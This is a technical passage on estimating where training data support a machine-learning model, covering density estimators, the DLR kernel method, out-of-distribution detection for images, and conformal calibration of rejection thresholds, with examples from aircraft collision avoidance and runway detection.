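If the engineer accepts any speed whose estimated density is more than 10 per cent of the density at 50, a width of 3 leaves 60 outside the region. A width of 5 includes 60, even though the density still dips there. At a width of 10, the two bumps merge into a single peak at 60, the one speed the operators avoid, so no threshold can exclude 60 and keep 50. With a width of 0.2, the region is too narrow and excludes an engine running at 51.

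Rules of thumb for h depend on the number of records, N. A common form of Scott's rule multiplies the standard deviation, here 10, by N^(−1/(d+4)). This gives a width of 2.5 for 1,000 records but 5.5 for 20, which is wide enough to hide the hole at a 10 per cent threshold. The kernels also widen as the number of parameters, d, increases. Schultz and colleagues warn that KDE may reveal little about the training data when the number of features is very large.

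### Mixtures, one-class support vector machines and isolation forests

A Gaussian mixture describes the density with a few broad components instead of one bump per record:

p̂(x) = Σ πₘ N(x; μₘ, Σₘ), for m = 1 to M.

Each component of a Gaussian mixture has a mean, a covariance matrix and a weight πₘ, and the weights add up to 1. With one component (M = 1), the density's level sets are the Mahalanobis ellipsoids. Engineers often choose M by the Bayesian information criterion, which balances goodness of fit against the number of parameters. A component may stretch across a gap in the data if M is too small, or shrink onto a few near-duplicates if M is too large. A mixture of eight components in five dimensions has 167 free parameters. The fit can also depend on its random starting point, so an engineer should record the seed.

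A one-class support vector machine (SVM) estimates only the boundary. It accepts an input when

f(x) = Σ αᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²) − ρ ≥ 0.

Training sets the weights αᵢ and the offset ρ. Most weights are zero, and the records with positive weights are called support vectors. The setting ν is an upper limit on the share of training records left outside and a lower limit on the share that become support vectors. With 1,000 records and ν = 0.05, at most 50 records fall outside and at least 50 are support vectors. The other setting, γ, controls the kernel width. A large γ makes the kernels narrow, so the boundary wraps around individual records, while a small γ fills in holes. Schweidtmann and colleagues reverse these two effects, which is inconsistent with the formula they print. They also note that choosing γ automatically is difficult.

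Each tree in an isolation forest repeatedly picks a parameter and a value at random and splits the records there, until every record is alone or the tree reaches a depth limit. Unusual inputs take few splits to isolate. An input x scores 2^(−L(x)/c(n)), where L(x) is the average number of splits for x over all trees and c(n) is the average expected for n records, about 10 when n is 256. Scores near 1 mean poor support. Because the splits run parallel to the axes, two clusters in opposite corners can make the empty corners in line with them look better supported than they are. There are no splits beyond the last recorded value, so an input slightly outside the data can score the same as one a hundred times farther away.

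### The DLR kernel method

Christensen and colleagues wanted a region that engineers could use in a safety argument, so they designed a calculation that gives the same result whenever the inputs are the same, whatever the order of the records. Each record xᵢ gets a Gaussian kernel with a maximum of 1:

αᵢ(x) = exp(−½ (x − xᵢ)ᵀ Σᵢ⁻¹ (x − xᵢ)).

The total affinity combines the kernels with a formula called a noisy-OR:

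α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x)).

If each αᵢ were the chance of an independent event, α would be the chance that at least one happens. Two records that each contribute 0.5 give an α of 0.75, and a third such record raises it to 0.875. The researchers set the affinity threshold ζ by conformal calibration on held-out records.

KDE divides by the number of records, but the noisy-OR does not, so tiny contributions accumulate. A thousand distant records with an affinity of 0.001 each combine to give 0.63. In a test on a square with sides of 10 units and one corner cut off, the estimated region grew as records were added with kernel widths held fixed. The farthest accepted point went from 1.0 to 3.4 units beyond the true boundary.

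To prevent this, the method sets the widths from the gaps between records. Let g be the median distance from a record to its nearest neighbour, and let dᵢₖ be the gap along parameter k between record i and its nearest neighbour. The squared width of the kernel along that parameter is

σᵢₖ² = (κ − λ) exp(−dᵢₖ/g) + λ, with κ = g² ln N.

The floor λ is κ·e⁻¹⁰ and only prevents numerical problems. With 1,000 records, the widest kernels extend 2.6 median gaps. A record whose neighbour is one median gap away along a parameter gets a width of about 1.6 gaps, and one whose neighbour is five gaps away gets only 0.2. An isolated record therefore supports very little of the space around it. g shrinks as the dataset grows, and with more records the overshoot in the same test fell to 0.1 units. The researchers also prove that, for records drawn evenly from a region with a reasonably regular boundary,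 the volume where the estimated and true regions disagree goes to zero as the dataset grows.

Engineers may also know of points that must stay outside the region. The method requires each point's affinity to be at most ξ, a limit below ζ. If any point exceeds ξ, the algorithm takes the one with the highest affinity and shrinks the kernel that contributes most to it by a fixed factor. It repeats this until every excluded point complies, which provably takes a finite number of steps. In 72 test configurations, the shrinking removed at most 5 per cent of the valid held-out points that had been inside the region. The guarantee applies only to the listed points, so an unsafe area with no listed points still needs a rule in the engineering envelope.

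When the formula is programmed directly, ordinary floating-point arithmetic can round the affinity to exactly 1. This happened for 26.3 per cent of the test points in the large vertical dataset, where the threshold was 0.9923. The researchers therefore sum the logarithms of the terms 1 − αᵢ(x) and compare the total with ln(1 − ζ).

### Comparison on known shapes

Christensen and colleagues compared their method with six others on artificial domains with known boundaries, using 1,000 records for each. Precision is the share of accepted points that lie in the domain, and recall is the share of points in the domain that a method accepts. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises performance across all thresholds in one number, with 1 as the best value.

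| Domain | Convex hull | Nearest neighbours (k = 5) | KDE | Gaussian mixture | One-class SVM | Isolation forest | DLR kernel method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square with a corner cut off | 0.988 | 0.991 | 0.996 | 0.998 | 0.995 | 0.952 | 0.992 |
| Ring | 0.901 | 0.991 | 0.995 | 0.998 | 0.817 | 0.918 | 0.990 |
| Two discs | 0.482 | 0.984 | 0.996 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.972 | 0.985 |
| Curved band | 0.332 | 0.970 | 0.986 | 0.983 | 0.337 | 0.821 | 0.970 |
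| Five-dimensional domain | 0.632 | 0.854 | 0.692 | 0.882 | 0.868 | 0.675 | 0.856 |

The Gaussian mixture did best or nearly best in every experiment. The DLR method almost tied with plain neighbour distance, so the reasons to choose it are its other properties. Differences of a few thousandths mean little, since all the experiments used a single random seed. Some of the low scores may also come from tuning. The researchers chose the KDE width by how well the estimate fitted its own training records, which favours narrow kernels because each record lies at the centre of its own kernel. They chose the SVM's settings by its average margin on the training records. On the curved band, the SVM did hardly better than the hull, as would be expected if its kernel were far too wide.

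The ring example shows that a summary score can hide serious errors. With the affinity threshold fixed at 0.5, the hull had a slightly higher IoU with the true ring than the DLR kernel method, at 0.898 against 0.892. The hole is a sixteenth of the full disc's area, so a hull that covers it lowers its IoU only slightly. But the hull's wrongly accepted points were on average 0.358 units from the true boundary, compared with 0.144 for the kernel method, whose errors formed a thin rim. If the hole represented a dangerous engine speed, accepting points in it would be worse than accepting points in the rim.

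### Results in collision avoidance

To test holes in realistic data, Christensen and colleagues declared off limits the part of the vertical collision-avoidance domain where two aircraft are within 300 feet of each other in altitude and at most 8 seconds from their closest approach. They built the allowed region from 20,000 records outside this forbidden region and could add the 62,192 records inside it as excluded points. The table shows how many held-out points from the forbidden region each method wrongly accepted.

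| Method | Wrongly accepted |
|---|---|
| Convex hull | 54.7% |
| DLR kernel method, no excluded points supplied | 4.2% |
| DLR kernel method, with excluded points | 0.55% |

Most of the improvement came from following the data more closely than a hull can. Supplying the excluded points then took 4,389 adjustment steps and changed only 235 of the 20,000 kernels.

In the tests on the full datasets, much of the known domain turned out to be unsupported, and adjusting the threshold did little to change this. Lowering it from its calibrated value almost to zero raised recall only from 0.592 to 0.633 for the vertical component and from 0.461 to 0.655 for the horizontal one. Precision stayed above 0.99 at every threshold, whereas accepting every test point would have given 0.79 for the vertical component and 0.74 for the horizontal one.

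More records from the same source would probably not have widened the region. Two random subsets of 5,000 vertical records gave recalls of 0.633 and 0.634 at the lowest threshold, the same as all 622,110 records. The researchers would have needed records of different situations.

The method was much less dependable in the sparse five-dimensional domain. It ranked points reasonably well at every width setting tested, with areas under the curve between 0.825 and 0.909. But with the standard width rule and a threshold of 0.5, it accepted 86.4 per cent of the points outside the true domain, and the IoU was at most 0.029. A narrower setting raised the IoU to as much as 0.591. The calibrated threshold greatly reduced these false acceptances, rejecting between 93.6 and 99.8 per cent of outside points in tests on three domains, including this one. The researchers suggest that kernels should get narrower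 as parameters are added, but leave the exact rule to future work.

All the test data came from the same sources as the records used to build the regions. The tests did not cover operating conditions that drift away from the recorded ones, or forbidden points mislabelled as valid. Dense data do not prove that operation is safe. The forbidden region in the experiment takes up 2 per cent of the vertical domain's volume but holds 10 per cent of the records, so the method would have counted it as well supported if engineers had not excluded it.

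### Choosing a method

The number of parameters matters most, because it determines how thinly the records are spread. Dividing each continuous parameter into ten intervals and keeping each advisory separate gives the vertical collision-avoidance domain 9,000 cells, with an average of 69 records each. The horizontal domain has six continuous parameters and five advisories, so its 385,925 records are spread over 5 million cells, or about one record for every 13 cells. The limits on parameters and data in this table are rules of thumb.

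| Method | Parameters and data | Work for each new input | Ease of audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-parameter range | Any number of parameters, few records | Two comparisons per parameter | Very easy, a list of limits |
| Convex hull | A handful of parameters, one cluster without holes | One linear program | Fair, exact but hard to picture beyond three parameters |
| Mahalanobis distance | Tens of parameters, at least ten records for each | One small matrix product | Easy, a mean and a matrix |
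| Nearest neighbours | Up to about ten parameters, hundreds of records or more | A search through the records | Easy, a reviewer can look at the neighbours |
| KDE | Up to about five parameters, thousands of records | One kernel per record | Fair, depends on the width |
| Gaussian mixture | Up to about ten parameters, hundreds of records per component | One matrix product per component | Fair, if the seed and number of components are on record |
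| One-class SVM | Up to about ten parameters, hundreds of records | One kernel per support vector | Hard, the weights have no plain meaning |
| Isolation forest | Tens of parameters, hundreds of records | One path through each tree | Hard, hundreds of random trees |
| DLR kernel method | Tested on up to twelve parameters, weak when data are sparse | One kernel per record | Good for reproducibility, but with several constants to justify |

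Neighbour distance is a sensible starting point for most projects. It has few settings, it can detect holes, and when it rejects an input, an engineer can see how far away the nearest examples were. The DLR method is worth the extra work if there are known forbidden points or if a certification authority will want to rebuild the region exactly. A smooth score is better when an optimiser searches for the best design, because neighbour distance has kinks where the nearest record changes. Schweidtmann and colleagues added the SVM's boundary to such a search as a constraint, so that the optimiser cannot select a design outside the training-supported region.

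The computation needed at run time rarely rules out a method on a desktop computer, but it may on an aircraft's computer. With 600,000 records in five dimensions, the DLR method checked 10,000 inputs in 3.17 seconds on a machine with a powerful graphics card. Using only the 512 nearest kernels for each input halved the time and changed 3.2 per cent of the decisions. Omitting kernels can only lower the affinity, so every change was from accepted to rejected. Using fewer records from the start may be a better way to reduce computation, since the 5,000-record subsets lost little.

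Whichever method engineers choose, they should run a second one on the same data. In *A Quantitative Structure-Activity Relationship for Human Plasma Protein Binding*, a range check on rotated axes put three of 42 test compounds outside the domain, while neighbour distance put two outside with k = 5 and one with k = 25. The disagreement was much larger on the vertical collision-avoidance data, where the DLR region at its lowest threshold had an IoU of 0.737 with a region based on neighbour distances but only 0.25 with a KDE level set. Inputs on which two methods disagree are good candidates for expert review or new measurements.

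Some regions also have to make sense to the people who run the machine. According to *Regularized Operating Envelope with Interpretability and Implementability Constraints* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019), a learned boundary for an industrial plant may accept two settings and reject one between them, which operators find hard to follow. The paper therefore allows only regions made of one or more separate boxes with sides parallel to the axes. Engineers could do the same with a training-supported region by fitting a few boxes inside it. This would exclude some supported inputs, but an operator could read the limits from a card.

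## Images, text and other inputs with many dimensions

A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, and one of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528. The estimators for altitude and speed would be a poor guide to where the model is reliable if engineers applied them to these numbers. In practice, engineers can compare a few readable conditions, such as light and blur, with those in the training data, and measure how far the model's internal features for an image lie from its features for the training images.

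### Sparse data and the convex hull

Splitting every pixel value of the smaller photograph into two levels, dark and bright, gives about 10⁹²⁵ cells. A million photographs would leave almost all of them empty. An image classifier can still work because it learns to ignore most pixel differences, while a density estimate over the pixels includes all of them.

The convex hull fails for a similar reason. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, cite a theorem about points spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball. As d grows, a new point almost certainly falls inside the hull of N earlier points if N exceeds 2^(d/2)/d, and outside it if N is smaller. This threshold is about 1,100 points for 30 dimensions and 11 trillion for 100. These figures are rough because the theorem holds only in the limit of large d.

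Real images behave similarly. The researchers ran photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection, through a trained recognition network and picked some of its 512 internal features at random. With 10 features, 90 per cent of the test images lay inside the hull of the training images. The share fell to 26 per cent with 20 features and 1 per cent with 30. A hull check on all 512 would reject nearly every new image, including those the network recognises correctly.

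In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) disputes part of this. He used an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a few numbers and rebuilds the input from them, to find a low-dimensional space underlying the features. Most test images lay inside the hull in that space. But he found that hull membership did not seem to be the relevant criterion, so neither side's results give much support to a hull check.

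Long signals are a less extreme case. The helicopter weight estimator receives 350 numbers, but speed changes little in half a second, so its recordings probably lie close to a flat subspace with far fewer dimensions. The number of records needed for the hull to contain new inputs depends on the dimension of that subspace. Balestriero and colleagues showed that even data on a single curve need exponentially many records if the curve bends through every dimension.

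### Why the most probable input can be untypical

In many dimensions, the point with the highest density can be unlike anything in the data. For example, a Gaussian with 3,072 independent coordinates, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, has its highest density at the centre, about 10⁶⁶⁷ times the density at a typical point. Yet more than 99.9 per cent of draws lie between 53 and 58 units from the centre, because the region near the centre has almost no volume. If pixels were independent noise of this kind, the picture with the highest density would be an even grey that no camera would ever record.

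A typicality test is meant to correct for this. It accepts an input only if its log-density is close to the average for the distribution, so it rejects the grey picture because its log-density is too far above that average.

Generative models, which learn a density over whole images, have a related problem. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained one called Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. The model gave a higher likelihood to SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, than to new CIFAR-10 photographs. In bits per dimension, where a lower figure means a higher likelihood, CIFAR-10 scored 3.464 and SVHN 2.389, a gap of about 3,300 bits over an image's 3,072 dimensions. Two other types of generative model had the same problem. A Glow model trained on SVHN, however, did not give CIFAR-10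 a higher likelihood.

Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, explain the effect with a formula from earlier work. Let P be the familiar distribution, Q the unfamiliar one and p_θ the model's density. The difference in average log-likelihood is

E_P[log p_θ] − E_Q[log p_θ] = KL(Q‖p_θ) − KL(P‖p_θ) + H(Q) − H(P).

KL measures how badly the model's density fits a distribution, and the entropy H measures how varied the distribution is. A perfect fit makes KL(P‖p_θ) zero but does not change either entropy. Images of house numbers are simpler than images of animals and vehicles, so H(Q) − H(P) is negative and can outweigh the other terms.

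To test this, Kim and Yoon added random noise to the house numbers, which raises their entropy. They measured detection by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen familiar input gets a better score than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. In earlier work, the AUROC for this pair of datasets was below 0.1. With slightly noisy house numbers, it was close to 1, even though the pictures still showed house numbers.

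One method adds more noise to images whose features are less similar to stored training features. It worked about as well when its density model received the noise without the image, so the useful information came from comparing the features.

Better density models do not solve the problem. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) reports that partly trained models mostly detected unfamiliar images better than fully trained ones. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) fitted Gaussian mixtures to image features and found that detection improved steadily as they deliberately worsened the fit. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists repairs that other researchers have proposed, such as likelihood ratios and corrections for image complexity. A threshold on one of these repaired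 scores no longer marks a level set of the training density, so an engineer who uses one should describe it as a different score from density.

### Density and the choice of coordinates

Because density level sets depend on the scale of measurement, Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that even an exact density cannot settle which inputs are anomalous. If z = f(x) is a reversible change of coordinates with one parameter, the new density is

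p_Z(z) = p_X(x) / |dz/dx|.

Suppose a pixel's stored brightness x lies between 0 and 1 and has density 2x across the training images, so bright values are more common. Image files usually store brightness on a curve, and the light intensity is roughly x to the power of 2.2. An engineer could reasonably use either scale. The table also includes x², which has density 2x/2x = 1 everywhere.

| Scale | Density at a dark value (x = 0.1) | Density at a bright value (x = 0.9) |
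|---|---|---|
| Stored brightness, x | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Square of the stored brightness, x² | 1 | 1 |
| Light intensity, x^2.2 | 1.44 | 0.93 |

The bright value has nine times the density of the dark one on the stored scale, but a lower density than the dark one on the intensity scale. Both scales describe the same images, and the check uses the exact density on each. If the engineer sets the threshold to keep 95 per cent of the training images, the check rejects the darkest 5 per cent on the stored scale (x below 0.22) and the brightest 5 per cent on the intensity scale (x above 0.97).

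Le Lan and Dinh prove two stronger results. For almost any ranking of the inputs, some reversible change of coordinates produces densities with that ranking. With two or more parameters, some reversible change leaves the overall distribution unchanged but swaps the densities of a chosen ordinary point and a chosen anomaly. Typicality tests have the same weakness because they use the same densities.

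The argument doesn't rule out density estimates for altitude and Mach number, because engineers can choose and defend a scale on which equal steps have about the same effect on the model. Nobody chose the scale of pixel values for this purpose. Text models assign probabilities to sequences of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and Le Lan and Dinh note that the choice of tokens is similarly arbitrary.

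One remedy is to divide p(x) by a second density that describes the expected anomalies. A change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. However, engineers must specify what the anomalies look like. For a landing camera, they could do that for fog or a dirty lens, but hardly for everything that might appear on a runway.

### A check on readable conditions

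Describing each input by a few measured conditions leaves few enough dimensions for the standard estimators to handle. The table gives examples for a camera used to detect a runway during landing.

| Condition | How to measure it | A gap that the check could find |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Sun angle from the clock and position, average brightness of the image | No training flights at dusk |
| Altitude and distance | Altimeter and navigation system | Few images from far away |
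| Blur | Sharpness of edges, vibration sensor | Training images only from a steady camera |
| Site | Position, compared with a list of recorded airports | No airports surrounded by snow |

Engineers can set limits on these conditions and also estimate how densely the training data cover combinations of them, such as a blurred image at dusk. For that estimate, they should count landings rather than video frames, because frames from the same landing are near-duplicates.

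Torens and Gupta (2025), in *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation*, outline a tool that uses one formal model of such conditions both to generate simulated flights and to supply the limits for an in-flight monitor. The simulated flights take place inside and at the edges of the ODD, with varying rain, snow, fog and daylight. For cars, Sun, in *Operational Design Domain Monitoring and Augmentation for Autonomous Driving*, feeds failure rates from earlier tests into the monitor, so its warnings can reflect how often the system failed in similar conditions.

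This check detects familiar scenes in unfamiliar conditions. In another example from Sinha and colleagues, the delivery drone's vision model was trained on daytime images but the drone flies at night, and a clock would be enough to detect the mismatch. The check cannot detect an unfamiliar object in good light, such as a lorry parked on the runway at noon, because the object changes none of the conditions in the table.

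### A check on the model's features

For the second check, engineers run the training images through the network and record the features at one of its last layers. They then measure how far each new image's features are from the recorded ones. With the Mahalanobis distance, they usually fit one mean per class and a shared covariance matrix, and score the new image by its distance to the nearest class mean. They can apply nearest-neighbour distance to the features without changing the method.

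A covariance matrix for 512 features has 131,328 separate entries, so a small dataset is not enough to estimate it well. The nearest-neighbour check needs no covariance matrix, but it needs the stored features at run time, which take up about 2 gigabytes for a million images. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) summarises the features with boxes, as a compromise between the two methods.

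For long signals, engineers can choose which features to calculate. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that learn by trial and error, includes a detector that describes each window of a signal by a few properties. For the helicopter, these could be the average and the steepest change of each flight parameter. *OOD-RL-Bench* cautions that the result depends on the chosen features and the length of the window. For example, a fault that takes ten minutes to develop can be missed in a 12-second window.

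Feature distance is a poor substitute for the check on conditions. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) reports that detectors that use an already trained classifier performed close to chance on small changes in image conditions and improved only when the change was large. *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) tests whether detectors can find unfamiliar objects when the permitted images vary widely in appearance. Existing detectors reached an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.69, while the paper's own method reached about 0.80.

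The score can also become unreliable at a new site. *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (2026) tests how well feature distances detect abnormal events in surveillance video. On video from the dataset that supplied the normal examples, nearest-neighbour distance had an AUROC of 0.707 and Mahalanobis distance 0.704. On other datasets, the averages fell to 0.505 and 0.497. Because two very different distances failed alike, the paper attributes the drop to the features, which mostly encode the appearance of a particular scene. A runway camera's score could likewise reflect the scenery at a new airport and no longer separate ordinary images from strange ones.

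### Monitoring both levels in a landing system

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) combines both levels in a design for runway detection. The ODD monitor checks flight data and weather, or properties of the image such as brightness, contrast and the geometry of the runway. The OOD monitor checks for images that satisfy the ODD but differ from the training data, and so are unsupported inputs in the sense used here.

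They add a third monitor for images outside the "model scope", the set of inputs on which the model is accurate enough. It checks the model's internal states or outputs for abnormal behaviour. A separate monitor makes sense because a model may handle an unfamiliar image correctly and fail on a familiar one. But engineers know the model's scope only from tests, so this monitor too can learn only from failures people have found or provoked.

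*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a more specific version. Engineers first identify the internal features that the final output depends on and that correspond to meaningful content in the image. If those features are absent for a new image, the system discards the estimate, even if the picture looks normal and its confidence appears high. This paper classifies OOD detection as a check on outputs, whereas Dario and colleagues define it by distance from the training data. A requirement for "OOD monitoring" should therefore specify the signal the monitor uses.

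### Feature collapse

Distances between features help detect unfamiliar inputs only if the network gives those inputs different features from familiar ones. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The network could separate its three classes without learning what distinguishes a dog from a cat, and its features for the two overlapped heavily. The Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

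This is called feature collapse. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with two clusters of points in a plane. An unconstrained network mapped the whole plane onto a line, which placed a point far from both clusters on top of one of them. No distance threshold can then separate that point from the cluster, because the information about its original position is lost.

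Their remedy is to make the network roughly preserve distances. For any two inputs x and x′, the features f should satisfy

a‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ b‖x − x′‖,

where a and b are positive constants. The lower limit prevents distant inputs from landing on the same features, and the upper limit stops a tiny change in the input from causing a huge jump. The researchers approximate this with connections that carry each layer's input forward and a cap on how much a layer can stretch distances.

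One experiment tested two models that base their uncertainty on feature distance, with and without a constraint that preserves pixel distances in the features. CIFAR-10 images were the familiar inputs and house numbers the unfamiliar ones. The models' AUROCs for telling them apart were 0.498 and 0.876 without the constraint, and 0.959 and 0.958 with it. The constrained and unconstrained versions also used different network designs, so the constraint may not explain all of the improvement. Preserving pixel distances also has a drawback, because a small shift of the camera can change many pixels without changing the scene.

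Detection of unfamiliar images improves slowly as networks get larger. To find the best that any feature-based detector could do, Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, although a real detector never has the unfamiliar ones to train on. Even with the largest network they tested, the classifier's error was above 5 per cent on a set of images similar to ImageNet. Choosing the most useful feature directions for a given set of unfamiliar images raised the Mahalanobis AUROC by over 10 percentage points on average, but the best directions for one set made detection worse on others.

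The model's confidence does not solve the problem, because high confidence only means that the model favours one class over the others it was trained on. Li and colleagues tested a language model that classifies whether one sentence follows from another, with 96.3 per cent accuracy on familiar text. A confidence threshold that accepted 95 per cent of familiar examples also accepted over 92 per cent of examples from each of two other datasets. One of these datasets uses the same kind of task, so the model may have classified many of its examples correctly. The test therefore shows that confidence failed to detect a change of dataset, but not that it failed to detect errors.

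### What recent benchmarks found

The best detector depends on the network, so an engineer cannot choose one just because it won a published comparison. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, tested detectors on two types of network, trained on four image datasets with several training methods. They grouped the unfamiliar datasets into near, middle and far, using a separate network's features to measure their distance from the training images. They then used rank tests to find groups of detectors that did not clearly differ from the best.

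On convolutional networks, which build up an image from small patches, scores based on the margin between classes did best for datasets close to the training data. Scores based on the geometry of the features became more competitive as the datasets grew more distant. On vision transformers, which relate all parts of an image to each other, the leading detectors measured how much of a feature vector a simpler reconstruction failed to capture. In another comparison, of 21 detectors on 56 versions of one network, no detector was best for every training method.

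They then tried to predict a shortlist of good detectors from eight measurements of how tightly a network clusters its training classes. When a predictor built on one type of convolutional network was applied to another, the average shortfall from the best available detector was 55 to 80 per cent smaller than with the strongest single detector used every time. The predictor needed no unfamiliar images from the new network's use. This is a promising way to narrow the choice, but the test covered small-image benchmarks, and an engineer cannot tell from the shortlist how many unfamiliar runway images the chosen detector will miss.

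High scores on image benchmarks may also overstate how well a detector will work in use. *MOOD* (2026), a benchmark for models that predict the properties of materials, notes that image detectors commonly exceed an AUROC of 0.85, particularly when the unfamiliar images are very different from the training images. Inputs just beyond the training data are harder to detect, and an aircraft that flies slightly later in the evening than any training flight will meet these inputs first.

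### When not to claim support

Some inputs give engineers no sound basis for a density-based claim. The table lists the main cases and what they can do instead.

| Situation | Why the claim fails | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| The density is over raw pixels, long waveforms or text | Simple inputs can score well even if they are unfamiliar | Check readable conditions and features |
| Nobody can justify the scale of the inputs | Another reasonable scale gives a different region | Use a density ratio against named anomalies |
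| The features come from a classifier with few classes | Unfamiliar objects can share the features of familiar ones | Use a network trained on many classes, and test it on objects the system may meet |
| The data come from a few sites | The features may encode the scenery | Limit the ODD to those sites, or test on whole sites kept out of training |
| No realistic unfamiliar inputs are available for testing | The share that the check misses is unknown | Use the check only as an extra alarm |

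In the last case, the safety argument has to rest on the limits on operating conditions. A team with daytime images from 12 airports could restrict the camera system to those airports in daylight and test it at each one. The feature check could still raise an alarm when an image looks strange, but the absence of an alarm would not be evidence that the training data cover the image.

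## Choosing the threshold and testing it against prediction error

A support score ranks inputs by how well the training data covers them. The engineer must then decide how low a score can be before the system stops using the model's output. One way is to limit the false-exclusion rate, the share of inputs from the training distribution that the check wrongly rejects. This needs no labels and very little computation, but engineers still have to test whether low scores go with large prediction errors.

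### Split-conformal calibration

The engineer sets aside some records as a calibration set, keeps them out of training and density estimation, and computes a support score for each. Let n be the number of these scores and ε the false-exclusion budget, meaning the highest acceptable rate. The threshold is the k-th lowest calibration score, where

k = floor(ε(n + 1))

and floor means rounding down to a whole number. The check rejects any input that scores below the threshold. With 999 records and a budget of 1 per cent, ε(n + 1) is 10, so the threshold is the tenth-lowest score. With fewer than 99 records, k is zero and the method gives no threshold. In general, n must be at least 1/ε − 1, so a budget of one in 100,000 takes 99,999 records.

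The method works if the calibration records and the new input are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this. *Coverage-Guaranteed Prediction Sets for Out-of-Distribution Data* (2024) gives the key step of the proof, which is that the new score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places when all the scores are sorted. It falls below the k-th lowest calibration score only if it takes one of the first k places. The probability of a false rejection is therefore k/(n + 1), which is at most ε and equals 10/1,000 in the example. Ties can only lower this probability, because the check accepts an input that scores exactly the threshold. The proof assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution or the quality of the density estimate.

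*Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) expresses the same rule as a p-value. For a support score, p = (1 + c)/(n + 1), where c is the number of calibration scores at or below the new score. The check rejects the input if p ≤ ε. If three of the 999 calibration records score no higher than a new input, p is 0.004. Logging p with each decision is useful because engineers can then work out how the check would have behaved with a different budget.

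The 1 per cent is an average over calibration sets as well as over new inputs, a point that *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (2025) makes about conformal guarantees in general. With 999 independent records and no ties, the true rate will be above 1 per cent for nearly half of all calibration sets, and above about 1.6 per cent for one in twenty. An engineer who wants more certainty can use the fifth-lowest score as the threshold, which keeps the rate at or below 1 per cent for 97 calibration sets in 100. Christensen and colleagues tested their calibrated thresholds on artificial domains and measured rates of 0.63 to 1.10 per cent for a 1 per cent budget, presumably as averages over their 20 repetitions.

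### When the guarantee fails

Records from a time series are usually not exchangeable, because each resembles the one before it. Suppose the 999 calibration records come from ten flights, with about 100 records each, and records from the same flight have nearly the same score. The tenth-lowest score then belongs to the lowest-scoring flight. A new flight has a 1 in 11 chance of scoring lower than all ten, and if it does, the check rejects almost all its records. The average false-exclusion rate is therefore about 9 per cent, rather than the 1 per cent given by the formula.

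The solution is to treat each flight as one unit. The engineer takes the lowest score from each calibration flight and applies the same formula to those scores. A 1 per cent budget then requires at least 99 calibration flights, and it limits the share of flights with any false rejection. Each flight must also go entirely to training or entirely to calibration. Splitting a flight gives its calibration records near-duplicates in the training data, which makes their scores, and therefore the threshold, too high.

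Drift also breaks the guarantee. If the scores follow a normal distribution and a change in operations lowers them all by half a standard deviation, a threshold set to reject 1 per cent of inputs will reject 3.4 per cent. If they fall by a full standard deviation, it will reject 9.2 per cent. Many of the extra rejections may be justified, since the inputs have moved to where the data are thinner, but the engineer can no longer rely on the planned rate. *Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction* (2026) states that the calibration scores have to represent the scores that occur in use.

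For the same reason, the calibration set should keep conditions in the same proportions as in operation. Christensen and colleagues set it aside before they merge duplicates in the rest of the data. They compute the calibration scores after any adjustment that keeps forbidden points out of the region. If they shrank kernels after choosing the threshold, ordinary inputs would score lower than planned and the check would reject more of them.

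Faulty records in the calibration set can make the threshold too low. They tend to have the lowest scores, so ten of them among 999 could determine the threshold. The check would then reject very few good inputs, but it would also accept anything that scores as well as the best-scoring faulty record. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) treats the behaviour of conformal p-values under such contamination as an open question. Until there is a dependable correction, someone should inspect the lowest-scoring calibration records individually, about ten in this example, and remove only those with a demonstrable fault. Removing records that are unusual but valid would make the check reject more valid inputs.

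Calibration is harder with small datasets because each record used for calibration is unavailable for training. Hennhöfer and colleagues describe methods that divide the data into several parts and use each part in turn as the calibration set. These methods make better use of the data but lack the exact guarantee of a single split. Replacing the count of calibration scores with a smooth curve gives finer p-values but removes the guarantee entirely.

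Even when every assumption holds, the guarantee doesn't limit how many unsupported inputs the check misses. A random support score would meet a 1 per cent budget and let through 99 per cent of unsupported inputs. Engineers need examples of unsupported inputs to estimate the share that a real score misses.

### From rates to alarms

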